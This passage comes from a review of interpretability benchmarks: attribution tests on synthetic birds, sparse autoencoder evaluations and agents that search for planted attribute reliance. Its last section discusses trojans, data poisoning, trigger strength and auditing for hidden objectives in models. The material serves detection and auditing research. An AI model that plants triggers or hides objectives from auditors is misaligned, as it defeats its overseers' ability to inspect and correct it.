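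Several results on the birds did not hold on photographs. Integrated gradients worked better with a black reference image on the birds, but with a random-noise reference on photographs. Four of the five general methods in the first table had higher correctness on the vision transformer than on ResNet-50, but on photographs attribution methods did worse on the vision transformer. The bird test also doesn't show the accuracy BagNet loses in exchange for clear explanations. BagNet classified every test bird correctly, but its accuracy on ImageNet before the fine-tuning was 64 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for ResNet-50.

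The later benchmark supports the decision to show models incomplete pictures during training. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that the ranking of more than 15 attribution methods on ordinary ImageNet networks depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels, such as noise or a single colour. After the fine-tuning by Hesse and colleagues, this choice made little difference. The ranking with blank patches correlated at 0.99 with the ranking for random patches and at 0.96 with the ranking for blurred patches.

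The fine-tuned network still differs from the one an engineer wanted to understand, whereas BackX requires the model to stay the same during the test. Fine-tuning changed ResNet-50's probability for the correct class by 0.049 on average, more than a third of the difference between ResNet-50 and VGG-16 (0.133). Hesse and colleagues consider this change small, and it probably is for comparing attribution methods, but the extra training could weaken a trojan that someone was looking for.

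Recent papers still use the birds. *SIC* (2025) reports scores of 0.97 for completeness, 0.95 for contrastivity and 0.72 for correctness for a new self-explaining classifier. BagNet scores lower on completeness (0.93) but higher on correctness (0.76). *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses the birds, photographs from ImageNet, and collections of real birds and dogs to test a method that links saliency maps to named concepts. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) combines the drawn birds with photographs of birds, cars and pets, and uses the exact outlines of the parts to check whether a prototype always shows the same part.

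Other datasets adapt the approach to different images. *FunnyNodules* (2025) introduces customisable synthetic medical images for testing the correctness and contrastivity of explanations. synCUB and synCOCO provide pairs of images that differ in one attribute.

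## Sparse autoencoders tested on image pairs that differ in one attribute

Hesse and colleagues removed parts of generated birds to test explanations of a classifier's output. Changing one thing in a picture can also test the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each unit is meant to stand for one concept in a model's activations, such as a striped belly. A unit that stands for striped bellies should switch on when someone adds stripes to a bird's belly and changes nothing else. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*.

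### What low reconstruction error leaves open

To train an SAE on a vision model, the experimenter runs many pictures through the model and records its embedding of each one, a list of activations x. The SAE then calculates

z = σ(W(x − b))

x̂ = Vz + b

Here z has one number per unit, and the function σ sets most of these to zero. In the "TopK" version that Klotz and colleagues used, σ keeps the 32 largest. Training adjusts W, V and b to bring the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. Nothing in this procedure involves concepts, so a unit can help with reconstruction without matching anything a person would name.

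People usually interpret a unit by looking at the pictures that activate it most, but this can mislead them. In a TopK SAE with 2,048 units, the top four pictures for the unit that best matched the label "sports ball" were all related to tennis, but one showed no ball. The unit seems to respond to tennis scenes in general, which someone who saw only the pictures with balls would probably miss.

Common automatic scores have problems too. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. A popular score for whether a unit responds to similar pictures hardly differed among them. A score for how well the SAE preserves which pictures are close to each other was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

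### Making and checking the pairs

The synCUB pairs are based on CUB, a collection of bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes. For each edit, Klotz and colleagues gave the image-editing model Flux2 a photograph of a bird and a reference photograph with the desired attribute. They prompted it to change only that attribute and preserve the bird's identity, pose and background. This produced 3,063 pairs covering 43 attributes.

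A classifier trained on the original attributes then flagged any pair where it got the edited attribute wrong in either picture. Team members reviewed the flagged pairs, which were 54 per cent of the total, and removed 130, leaving 2,933 pairs overall. In a later blind check, reviewers rejected 10.7 per cent of a sample of unflagged pairs, and the paper puts the remaining error rate at roughly 10 per cent. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the blind reviewers also rejected 20.7 per cent of the flagged pairs they saw, whereas the original review had removed only about 8 per cent.

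The synCOCO pairs show everyday scenes from COCO, a collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. Flux2 removed every instance of one kind of object, such as all the umbrellas, from one image in each pair. Klotz and colleagues didn't try to add objects, since a car inserted in place of a table would rarely look plausible. They generated 9,000 pairs and kept 2,534 after an automatic check and a manual one. The manual check rejected 36 per cent of the pairs that had passed the automatic one, mostly because part of the object was still there.

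### Matching units to attributes

Before testing a unit on the pairs, the experimenters must decide which attribute it stands for. They do this on the original photographs. A unit counts as active on a picture if its value is above zero, and they compare the pictures that activate it with the pictures that have the attribute. The F1 score combines precision (the share of the unit's active pictures that have the attribute) with recall (the share of pictures with the attribute that activate the unit):

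F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 birds have striped bellies. Unit A is active on 60 pictures, 54 of which show striped bellies, so its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.54, and its F1 is 0.675. SAEs often split a concept among several units, so in addition to picking the single unit with the highest F1, Klotz and colleagues also build small groups. After choosing unit A, they look for the unit that best matches the 46 striped birds that A missed. Suppose unit B is active on 50 other pictures, including 36 of those birds. The group counts as active if either unit is, so it covers 90 of the 100 striped birds with 20 false alarms, and F1 rises to 0.86. They stop at three units, or earlier if another unit wouldn't help.

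A larger dictionary (the SAE's full set of units) is more likely to contain a good match by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

### Scoring one pair

An image pair might consist of a photograph of a bird with a solid belly and a copy edited to make the belly striped. Analysis of the unedited photographs might have linked units 17 and 204 to "striped belly" and unit 88 to "solid belly".

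| Group | Before the edit | After the edit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped belly (units 17 and 204) | Both off | 204 on | +1 |
| Solid belly (unit 88) | On | Off | −1 |

The paper's score, called TAPAScore, is

average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

This pair contributes 1 − (−1) = 2, the maximum. If unit 88 had stayed on, the pair would have contributed 1. In synCOCO, edits only remove objects, so the maximum is 1. Untrained SAEs and random activations score close to zero on both collections.

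The score depends only on whether a group is on or off. If unit 17 responded to stripes anywhere and the bird already had striped wings, the group would be on in both pictures and the change would be 0. Something similar happened with the attribute "orange upperparts", where three of the four top pictures showed birds with orange underparts instead. In a TopK SAE, an edit can also switch a unit off without lowering its value, by pushing another unit above it into the top 32.

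Klotz and colleagues also checked the groups for attributes that the edit was meant to leave unchanged. These groups switched on or off in 21 per cent of cases on synCUB and 12 per cent on synCOCO. They call this low, but with 40 untouched attributes, 21 per cent would mean about eight false changes alongside the real one. Changes in both directions would largely cancel out in the average, but if edited pictures tended to switch units off in general, this would raise the score on synCOCO. The 12 per cent figure may understate this risk, because most of the 80 kinds of object are absent from any given scene and their units are mostly off already. Having Flux2 redraw scenes without removing anything would be a useful control.

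### When larger dictionaries respond less well

Klotz and colleagues tested SAEs with 128 to 4,096 units on embeddings from CLIP and from DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. They compared four types of SAE. BatchTopK applies the limit of 32 active units to the average across a batch of pictures, JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each unit, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the large one. The table gives the number of units at which each score peaked on the birds, or describes the trend where there was no clear peak.

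| SAE type | Matching, CLIP | TAPAScore, CLIP | Matching, DINOv2 | TAPAScore, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,048 | Early peak, then a sharp fall | 2,048 | 256–512 |
| BatchTopK | 512 | Similar to matching | 512 | Fairly stable |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | Fairly stable | 4,096 | 256–512 |
| Matryoshka | 256 | Similar to matching | 256 | Best at the largest sizes |

The TopK results show the risk of larger dictionaries most clearly. As the dictionary grew, its units matched the annotations on ordinary photographs better but responded less reliably when the attribute itself changed. On synCOCO with CLIP, matching levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 units. TAPAScore then fell for TopK and BatchTopK, and for JumpReLU at 4,096. With DINOv2, the decline on synCOCO was mild. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. This is a reasonable default, but the Matryoshka results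 on DINOv2 show that the best size depends on the model and the type of SAE.

Reconstruction error kept improving as the dictionary grew, so it wouldn't have revealed the decline on synCOCO. The decline may occur because a large dictionary splits "striped belly" into units for particular striped species. Together, these units would match the original photographs well, but they might all fail to activate on an edited bird that combines stripes with the body of a species that normally has no stripes. Comparing edits that produce common combinations with edits that produce rare ones would test this explanation.

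### Can a language model predict a unit's activity?

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) describe a test that needs no annotated attributes in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They adapted a method from research on language models:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of small patches of each picture.
2. Divide the pictures that most activate a unit into a 4 × 4 grid, and have a captioning model describe each square.
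3. Show a language model the captions and activations for five pictures, and ask it what the unit responds to.
4. Give the language model its own explanation and the captions for ten other pictures, half of them chosen at random, and ask it to predict the activations.

The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Across 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and image collection, the SAEs accounted for 89 to 99 per cent of the variance in the embeddings, but the average prediction score ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. The prediction score also did not correlate strongly with any of the other six measures in the study, including a score for whether each unit responds to similar pictures.

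Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't prove a unit is meaningless, because the captions may omit what it responds to. When they shuffled the captions, the score fell to about zero, so the captions do carry relevant information. They also compared the language model's scores with those of 16 people on two units, which stood for branches and water. The scores correlated at 0.62, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

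The SAEs may also be atypical, because they were not very sparse. The basic type had about half of its units active at a time and the TopK type about a fifth. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports more favourable results, including interpretable features and competitive performance on unfamiliar kinds of images with DINOv2. The two findings are compatible, since features can be useful for a task even if a language model can't predict them from captions.

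### Is the SAE at fault, or the model?

The annotations in synCUB describe the images, so they don't establish that CLIP represents an attribute. If no SAE unit responds to a striped belly, the SAE may have failed to isolate that attribute, or CLIP's embedding may not contain it.

A supervised probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to predict the attribute from the embedding, helps to separate these possibilities. If the probe succeeds on new pictures and the SAE has no matching units, the information was available and the SAE didn't isolate it. Klotz and colleagues trained such a probe for every attribute, and on the birds with CLIP, all four types of SAE had matching scores well below the probes'. So the SAEs account for part of the shortfall. A second probe, trained on the SAE's units instead of the embedding, could show whether the SAE lost the information or spread it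 over many units.

A failure of the first probe is harder to interpret. The model may not represent the attribute, it may represent it in a way that a simple probe can't read, or the probe may have had too few examples. For example, purple underparts are so rare in CUB that none of the four top pictures for the matching units showed them. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to the SAE having had too few examples, and a probe would have had the same difficulty. Comparing the embeddings of an edited pair is a useful further check. If they are almost identical, the SAE has very little information for telling the two images apart, because the embedding is its only input.

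### Activations with known directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoid the ambiguity in *SynthSAEBench* by generating the activations themselves, without images or a vision model. Their standard benchmark has 16,384 features. Each feature i has a known direction d_i in a space of 768 dimensions, and a program creates an activation vector by adding up the features that are present:

a = Σ c_i d_i + b

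The strength c_i is zero for absent features, and on average about 34 features are present at once. There are far more features than dimensions, so the feature directions must overlap slightly. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only if a more general one does, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". Every feature is in the activations by construction, so if an SAE misses one, the reason can't be that the model doesn't represent it.

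Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88 when each unit served as a detector for the feature closest to it. Supervised probes reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The gap understates what the SAEs missed, because they had only 4,096 units. At least three-quarters of the features had no unit of their own, and the average over units leaves these out. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the narrow width because they expect SAEs for real language models to have fewer units than the model has features. They regard the resulting mixture of features as the problem to solve.

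The benchmark also shows that good reconstruction can be a misleading sign of feature recovery. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active units one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When the directions overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. Yet they had the highest average prediction score in the study by Chiaburu and colleagues, at 0.35, compared with 0.26 for the basic type and 0.08 for TopK. Sparsity may explain the difference, since the Matching Pursuit SAEs in that study had less than 1 per cent of their units active, far fewer than the others, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the types at similar numbers of active units.

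These results are strong evidence that current SAEs can fail even when every concept is a single direction, the situation they were designed for. The size of any failure on a vision model is less certain, because nobody knows how many features a real model has or how much they overlap.

### Representing an attribute and using it

A model can represent an attribute without using it for a task. In the earlier X-ray example, an SAE might have a unit that responds perfectly to the hospital's timestamp, and a probe might detect the timestamp in the embedding, even though the diagnosis depends only on the lung. The synCUB test can't show whether a model uses an attribute, because it changes the picture and measures the unit's response, not a later decision. CLIP and DINOv2 produce embeddings, so there is no decision to measure until someone adds a classifier.

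Changing a unit instead of the picture tests whether the model's prediction depends on the information that unit carries. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suppresses a unit inside a vision model, such as one for blue plumage, and observes how the predictions shift. If the predicted species changes, the prediction depended on that information. If the species stays the same, that is weaker evidence that the prediction didn't depend on it, because other units may carry the same information.

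The distinction matters for trojans too. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which studies language models, separates features that recognise a trigger from features that cause the resulting behaviour. A feature that only recognises the trigger could help an auditor find suspicious inputs, but suppressing it might not remove the trojan.

A short literature search found no test of whether an SAE isolates a planted trojan in a vision model. The closest vision example, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), studies a classifier for pneumothorax (air around the lung). A language model is shown the five X-rays that most activate an SAE unit and rates whether the unit responds to real evidence or a spurious cue, such as a chest drain. Because these ratings rely on top images, they can suggest which shortcuts to investigate but can't show that the classifier uses them.

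Reese and colleagues, whose SAE experiment on a language model was inconclusive, had more success with probes on other trojaned language models. For each trojan, they trained a probe at every layer to distinguish inputs that set off the trojan from inputs that didn't. The best layer's AUROC averaged 0.935. This suggests that information about a trojan is often easy to read from the activations, though the probes needed labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have.

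The same lack of examples could cause an SAE to fail. Suppose an auditor trains one on a classifier that labels any picture with a smiley as "bullfrog", using only clean pictures. Nothing in the training would lead the SAE to form a unit for smileys, so the lack of one would reveal little about the classifier. For a fair test, the auditor would train one SAE on clean pictures and another on pictures that include a few smileys, then check whether any unit responds to the smiley and whether suppressing that unit restores the correct label.

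## Language-model agents that search for planted attribute reliance

Sparse autoencoders and most of the earlier tools produce units, maps or images that a person has to interpret. An agent built on a language model can itself choose experiments, run them and state its conclusion in plain words. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) tested one such agent, SAIA, on about 130 models with a planted attribute reliance in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*.

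### MAIA and its synthetic neurons

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, SAIA's predecessor. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images, to write short programs. These programs can generate a picture from a text prompt, edit a picture, find the photographs that most activate a neuron, or measure the neuron's activation on a given picture. The agent reads the results and writes the next program.

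Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons to test MAIA against known answers. Each is an object detector with a text prompt such as "stripes", and its activation is the detector's confidence that the concept is in the picture. Some respond to a single concept, some to either of two (such as trains or instruments), and some to one concept only if another is present (such as a dog with a leash).

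Human judges saw the true rule and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched the rule better. They preferred MAIA's descriptions in 73 per cent of comparisons with MILAN, an earlier method that describes a neuron from its top images without experiments. They preferred MAIA's descriptions in 53 per cent of comparisons with human experts who used the same tools. The experts described only a quarter of the neurons, about 21, so 53 per cent is too close to even to show that either was better.

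### A bird detector that relies on beaches

Each of SAIA's test models consists of two existing networks and a rule. One network detects an object, and the other checks whether the picture has a certain attribute. Li and colleagues give the exact rule on their conference poster, with the example of a bird detector that relies on beaches:

- If the picture contains no bird, the model's score is a random number between 0 and 0.1.
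- If it contains a bird on a beach, the score is the detector's own score.
- If it contains a bird somewhere else, the score is (1 − α) × the detector's score.

The number α sets the strength of the reliance. Suppose the detector gives a gull a score of 0.8. On a beach, the model's score is also 0.8. In a park, it is 0.4 if α is 0.5, and 0.08 if α is 0.9. (The text of the paper describes α itself as the multiplier, which would make a higher α mean a weaker reliance, but the poster's formula fits the reported results.)

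The 18 categories of reliance are five colours, two materials, six settings, two genders, two age groups and a mixed group of object states, such as an open umbrella. The paper reports 130 models, although its lists contain 131. Thirty of these are "counterfactual" models, which reverse a common association. One is an apron detector that prefers aprons worn by men.

A strong reliance of this kind noticeably lowers a model's accuracy. Li and colleagues report that average accuracy is above 73 per cent without the reliance and falls by less than five points for values of α up to 0.3. At the highest values, accuracy is between 5 and 25 per cent. They tested SAIA with α at 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.9, an ordinary accuracy test would reveal a problem, as with Denain and Steinhardt's stark anomalies. The SAIA tests don't cover the milder reliance that an accuracy test could miss.

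### How the agent investigates a model

SAIA uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its language model and has much the same tools as MAIA. It doesn't examine the inside of the test model, only the scores for the pictures it submits. The poster shows an investigation of a suit detector whose planted reliance is on male wearers:

1. The agent retrieves the photographs with the highest scores and proposes attributes that they might share.
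2. It generates or edits pictures to test each proposal. Three pictures for black suits score 0.75, 0.63 and 0.22, and three for corporate settings score 0.83, 0.39 and 0.76.
3. It states a conclusion, in this case that the model relies on corporate settings.
4. A separate language model writes ten prompts for pictures of suits that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten for pictures that should score low. An image generator draws them, and the test model scores them.
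5. If the average scores of the two groups are too close together, the agent looks for a better explanation. Here, some corporate pictures score low and some others score high, so it starts a new round and tests the viewing angle and the wearer's gender.

The new conclusion is that the model relies on a man wearing the suit. In the next check, the pictures that should score high get 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72, and those that should score low get 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17, so the agent stops.

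Li and colleagues call steps 4 and 5 self-reflection. The agent can repeat the cycle up to ten times, but most runs end after two to four rounds. The check doesn't require knowing the planted attribute, so researchers can also use it on ordinary models. But a wrong conclusion can pass the check if two attributes tend to appear together. For example, if a model relied on gender and the image generator mostly drew men in offices and women elsewhere, the conclusion that the model relied on "corporate settings" would pass.

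### How much self-reflection helps

Li and colleagues' main measure is a predictiveness score, which is similar to the agent's own check. They generate ten pictures that should score high according to the agent's conclusion and ten that should score low. The predictiveness score is the fraction of pictures that score as expected. If nine of the first ten and eight of the second ten do, it is 17/20, or 0.85.

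They compared SAIA with three alternatives:

- a method like MILAN's, which uses only the top-scoring images
- an agent like MAIA, with the same tools and language model as SAIA but no self-reflection
- the best conclusion from ten separate runs of the MAIA-style agent, as measured by predictiveness.

SAIA's predictiveness rose over successive rounds and ended above all three, for both values of α. It approached the score of the true description, which served as an upper bound. Li and colleagues show these results in a graph, without exact values.

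Some of this gain is expected, because SAIA revises its conclusion until it does well on almost the same test used to evaluate it. The ten separate runs are a useful control because they also give the MAIA-style agent many attempts. SAIA's lead over them suggests that learning from a failed check helps more than simply trying again.

A second measure has GPT-4 read the true description of the planted reliance and two candidate descriptions, then choose the candidate closer to it in meaning. With α at 0.9, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description in 59 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the alternative. A score of 50 per cent would mean no difference. The improvement is modest, since SAIA would score 60 per cent if its description were better for one model in five and equally good for the rest.

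Neither measure shows how often SAIA found the planted attribute. GPT-4 has to choose a description even if both are wrong, and a description can predict most scores without naming the right cause. A count of correct answers would be easier to interpret.

### Two attributes at once, and reversed stereotypes

Li and colleagues did count correct answers for ten more models that rely on two attributes. Five give a full score only if both attributes are present, as in a wooden bench on a beach. The other five give a full score if either is present. The table shows how many of the two attributes each agent found.

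| Rule | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Both needed | MAIA-style | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Either is enough | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Either is enough | MAIA-style | 0 | 2 | 3 |

They suggest that the agents did poorly on the "either" models because an agent stops once it has found one attribute. But that can't explain the three models for which SAIA found neither attribute. For the bench detector, SAIA reported a preference for "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Park benches are often wooden, so this is close to one of the right answers, but it names the wrong property.

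The self-reflection check may also lead the agent to reject a partly correct answer. Suppose the agent concludes that the bench detector relies on wood. The pictures that should score low would show metal and plastic benches, but any of these benches on a beach would get a full score. The agent might then abandon "wood" instead of adding "or beach". The *FunnyBirds* deletions had a related problem, since removing one part has no effect when another part is enough.

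SAIA's predictiveness was also lower on the counterfactual models, though it still improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues think this is likely because the language model's existing associations limit the hypotheses it proposes and bias its interpretation of the results. The ordinary demographic models have the opposite problem, because a language model might guess, without running any experiments, that a tie detector gives higher scores when the wearer is a man. Asking the language model to guess each reliance from the object's name alone would be a useful baseline.

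The image generator has biases too. When prompted for "a person wearing a tie", it almost always produced a man. If the tie detector relies on men, these pictures all get high scores and the agent has nothing to compare them with. In a separate test on this detector, Li and colleagues controlled the share of men by rewriting the agent's prompts. The agent found the reliance at all five settings, from no men to only men, but it needed more rounds when the share of men was higher.

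They also made the generator ignore the prompt in half its calls. The agent detected and dealt with the problem in 80 per cent of the corrupted trials, sometimes by editing a real photograph instead.

### Findings in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues then used SAIA on two pretrained models, for which there is no planted answer. They used the first, CLIP, as a classifier by comparing pictures with text such as "A picture of a scientist". The agent concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. For the second, a version of the object detector YOLOv8 for autonomous driving, the agent reported that the detector relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and favours rear and 45-degree views of bikers.

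To check these conclusions, they compared the models' average scores on pictures with and without the reported attribute, using both generated images and real photographs.

| Concept | Generated, with | Generated, without | Real, with | Real, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (CLIP) | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Scientist (CLIP) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Wine glass (CLIP) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
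| Biker (YOLOv8) | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Pedestrian (YOLOv8) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

Every difference is in the predicted direction. Li and colleagues call this strong support for the view that results on generated images carry over to real ones. That seems too confident for CLIP, because its gap for wine glasses shrinks from 0.06 on generated images to 0.01 on photographs. A gap that small could be chance unless there were many photographs.

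The gaps for YOLOv8 are much larger on photographs, but photographs with and without a crosswalk may differ in other ways. People on a crosswalk might be closer to the camera or less hidden by cars. Editing the crosswalk out of the same photographs would isolate its effect.

It's also unclear whether all of these are flaws. A classroom is reasonable evidence that an adult is a teacher, and a model that didn't use it might do worse. But a pedestrian detector that misses people away from crosswalks would be dangerous. Li and colleagues leave it to the model's users to decide which cases are flaws.

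### Flaws built by rule and flaws learned in training

With a rule, the experimenter knows how the output depends on the attribute, but planting a bias through training data leaves more doubt. In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026), for example, a network learned to recognise squares, ellipses and hearts from pictures in which each shape appeared only in its own range of horizontal positions. The paper takes the network's 100 per cent accuracy on these pictures as confirmation that the shortcut is easy to learn. But a network that used only shape would also reach 100 per cent, so, as in AttributionLab, the experimenter has to test separately whether the network uses position.

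Even a rule leaves some uncertainty, because the two networks inside each of SAIA's test models were trained. The attribute network might treat any stretch of sand as a beach. The bird detector might have learned to rely on something else, such as open sky, and an agent that correctly reported this would be marked wrong.

The main drawback of using a rule is that its scores are unrealistically tidy. SAIA sees only pictures and scores, so using a rule instead of a single trained network affects the agent only through the scores. Under the rule, one attribute is either present or absent, and its absence always reduces the score by the same proportion. A trained classifier may rely on dozens of attributes to different degrees, and the effect of one may depend on the others. The benchmark therefore tests experimental reasoning in a simple case. It provides no evidence that the agent can read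 a learned network's internal workings, and little evidence that it could separate many weak influences.

One test of MAIA involved something closer to a learned flaw. Rott Shaham and colleagues used a network trained to classify four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed had its own type of background. They gave MAIA 50 informative neurons and asked which ones responded to a breed regardless of background, and it chose 22. A classifier that used only those neurons was 83.7 per cent accurate on test pictures with different backgrounds, compared with 73.1 per cent for the original network and 75.7 per cent for 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method.

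This is encouraging because MAIA had no images with balanced backgrounds. But the experimenters already knew that the network relied on spurious features, and the result measures accuracy, not whether MAIA described each neuron correctly.

### Attributes that the agent never tests

SAIA can only test an attribute if its language model proposes it and its image generator can draw it. The benchmark makes both easier, because the planted attributes are ordinary things, such as colours and kitchens, that an existing network had to be able to recognise. The agent's instructions also list the kinds of bias to consider, including settings and demographics. They give the examples of a dog classifier that scores white dogs higher and a surfboard classifier that scores surfboards higher on beaches, and both white and beach are among the benchmark's categories.

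The smiley trojan that Casper and colleagues planted would be much harder to find. Few people would think to paste a smiley into a photograph to see whether a classifier outputs "bullfrog", and a language model probably wouldn't either. The top-scoring photographs would help only if the collection included pictures with the smiley. Rott Shaham and colleagues point out that, in general, failing to find something with MAIA isn't evidence that it is absent.

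The benchmark also doesn't test for false alarms, because every model in it has a planted reliance. The agent is instructed to find one, and if no conclusion passes the check after ten rounds, SAIA returns the best one anyway. Setting α to zero would turn each test model into the plain object detector, which would provide a set of clean models with almost no extra work.

Searching a whole classifier takes considerable time and money. Li and colleagues report that a full ten-round investigation costs about $3 and that each round takes 10 to 20 minutes. At two to four rounds per class, checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes one after another would take two to eight weeks on their single graphics card and cost $0.60 to $1.20 per class. MAIA costs about the same per neuron. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports costs of about $65 to describe 100 neurons in a ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 in a vision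 transformer, including repeat runs for neurons that got no description the first time.

Newer methods depend less on a language model's first guesses. *UNBOX* (2026) repeatedly adjusts an image generator's text prompts to raise the probability that the classifier assigns to a class, but the generator must still be able to draw the feature. *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses automatic captions and language models to look for unexpected associations in models that link images and text. It can find a feature that nobody proposed, but only if a caption mentions it.

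Some of the scores used to evaluate *UNBOX* measure how closely the words it finds match the intended class. These scores have the same weakness as the pointing game, because, as the paper points out, a low score may reflect a real bias in the classifier instead of a fault in the method.

Agents might also find attributes to test by examining a model's internals. However, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that current tools for examining internals, such as those that describe a model's activations in words, haven't clearly improved the performance of interpretability agents.

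Feature synthesis may be a better source of ideas for vision models. Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey recognised the smiley in one tool's images, but many of the tools' other images misled people. An agent could treat such images as suggestions and test each one on real photographs. Running the agent on the ResNet-50 with twelve trojans, with and without the synthesised images, would show whether the images help it find triggers it would otherwise miss.

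## What finding a trojan shows about finding a hidden objective

A safety auditor may be looking for a hidden objective, which is a goal or tendency that a model learned in training but doesn't show in its ordinary behaviour. For example, a language model might favour one country's interests when it discusses policy but otherwise answer normally. Casper and colleagues use trojans as stand-ins for unknown bugs in general. Whether trojans can also stand in for hidden objectives depends on how much the two have in common.

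### From planted trojans to audits

The argument for using them this way has three premises:

1. A hidden objective can stay silent on the data at hand, as a trojan does on clean images, so an ordinary test set reveals neither.
2. To find either one, a tool must therefore help its user learn how the model behaves on inputs that nobody has collected.
3. If a tool can't find a planted flaw in conditions easier than those of an audit, there is little reason to trust it where the flaw is unknown.

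On this argument, an auditing tool must at least be able to find planted flaws, but finding them doesn't show that it would find a hidden objective. Casper and colleagues similarly describe the rediscovery of trojans as one way to gain evidence about a tool, but not a perfect or sufficient measure of its value.

The premise most open to dispute is the third, which assumes that the planted flaw is no harder for the tool to find than the hidden objective would be. If trojans are harder to find in some respect, a tool could fail the test and still be useful in an audit. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a tool would find a hidden objective if trojans are much easier to find.

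Casper and colleagues cite a 2021 proposal by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, for difficult debugging tasks of this kind. In his proposed game, an attacker modifies a model so that it violates a written specification, an auditor examines the model and describes the violation, and a judge who knows what the attacker did scores the description. The auditor can inspect the model's internals and run it on new inputs, but can't see the training data or the original model. An earlier version of the idea used an image classifier that labels any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle. Hubinger preferred to use language models, and eventually wanted to train a model to do the auditor's job.

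The vision tests are easier for the auditor than Hubinger's game. Hubinger's attacker tries to plant the worst violation that the auditor will miss, whereas Casper and colleagues chose triggers that most people would recognise and gave the tools the target class. In the 2024 competition, the two entrants who found every secret trigger also had a model without trojans, which Hubinger's auditor would have to train. Failures in the vision tests are therefore more worrying than failures in Hubinger's game would be, and successes are less reassuring.

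### How strongly models learn trojans

Casper and colleagues' warning that trojans may be unusually easy to find, because models learn them strongly, draws on Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), who in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* define the strength of a feature as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the model's average margin on images with the feature after training on exactly k such images. The margin measures how clearly the model favours the label. If the average margin on pictures with a smiley is 2.0 after training on 100 of them and 2.1 after training on 101, the strength at k = 100 is 0.1. A rare breed of dog is a strong feature by this definition because each extra picture raises the margin a lot, while grass is a weak one.

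Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They argue that a successful trojan has little effect when the training set contains no poisoned images and a large effect when it contains all of them, so the output must rise steeply somewhere in between. They checked the assumption on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, using eight poisoned versions and training 100,000 models on each. In seven versions, the estimated strength of the trigger separated poisoned images from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, the AUROC was only 0.61, because the random half of the data used to train each model already contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference. When each model was trained on 30 per cent of the data instead, the AUROC rose to 0.99.

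This check shows only that the trigger's strength is higher on pictures that contain it than on other pictures. It doesn't compare the trigger with other features. Khaddaj and colleagues came closer to that comparison in a second experiment, which searched for the groups of training images that share the strongest feature, without using information about which images were poisoned. Scores from this search separated the poisoned images from the rest with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.96, so the trigger was usually among the strongest features. However, the search is approximate, and the result covers only one small dataset.

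A feature can be strong in this sense without producing an effective trojan, because the definition measures how quickly a model learns from each example, not how often the trigger works. In one of the eight versions, the trigger's estimated strength separated out the poisoned images almost perfectly, even though the model still correctly classified 76 per cent of the test images with the trigger, compared with 87 per cent of the clean ones.

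Among the trojans that Casper and colleagues planted, the fork, a natural feature, had about twice as many poisoned images as the smiley, a patch, but worked only a third as often. The best synthesis tools still revealed natural features more often than patches, so a less effective trojan isn't always harder to find.

Reese and colleagues report a more direct test on language models, using trojans that had worked too rarely to be included in the official test sets. In the first experiment, on question answering, most of these weaker trojans had success scores between 0.1 and 0.4, while the official minimum was 0.75. The detectors did almost as well as they had on the original models, with a median drop in AUROC of less than 0.05. In the second experiment, four detectors that had been perfect on the original models varied widely on weaker trojans, and the worst fell to about chance. This experiment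 used only 12 models, but it shows that a detector can be perfect on strong trojans and still do poorly on weak ones.

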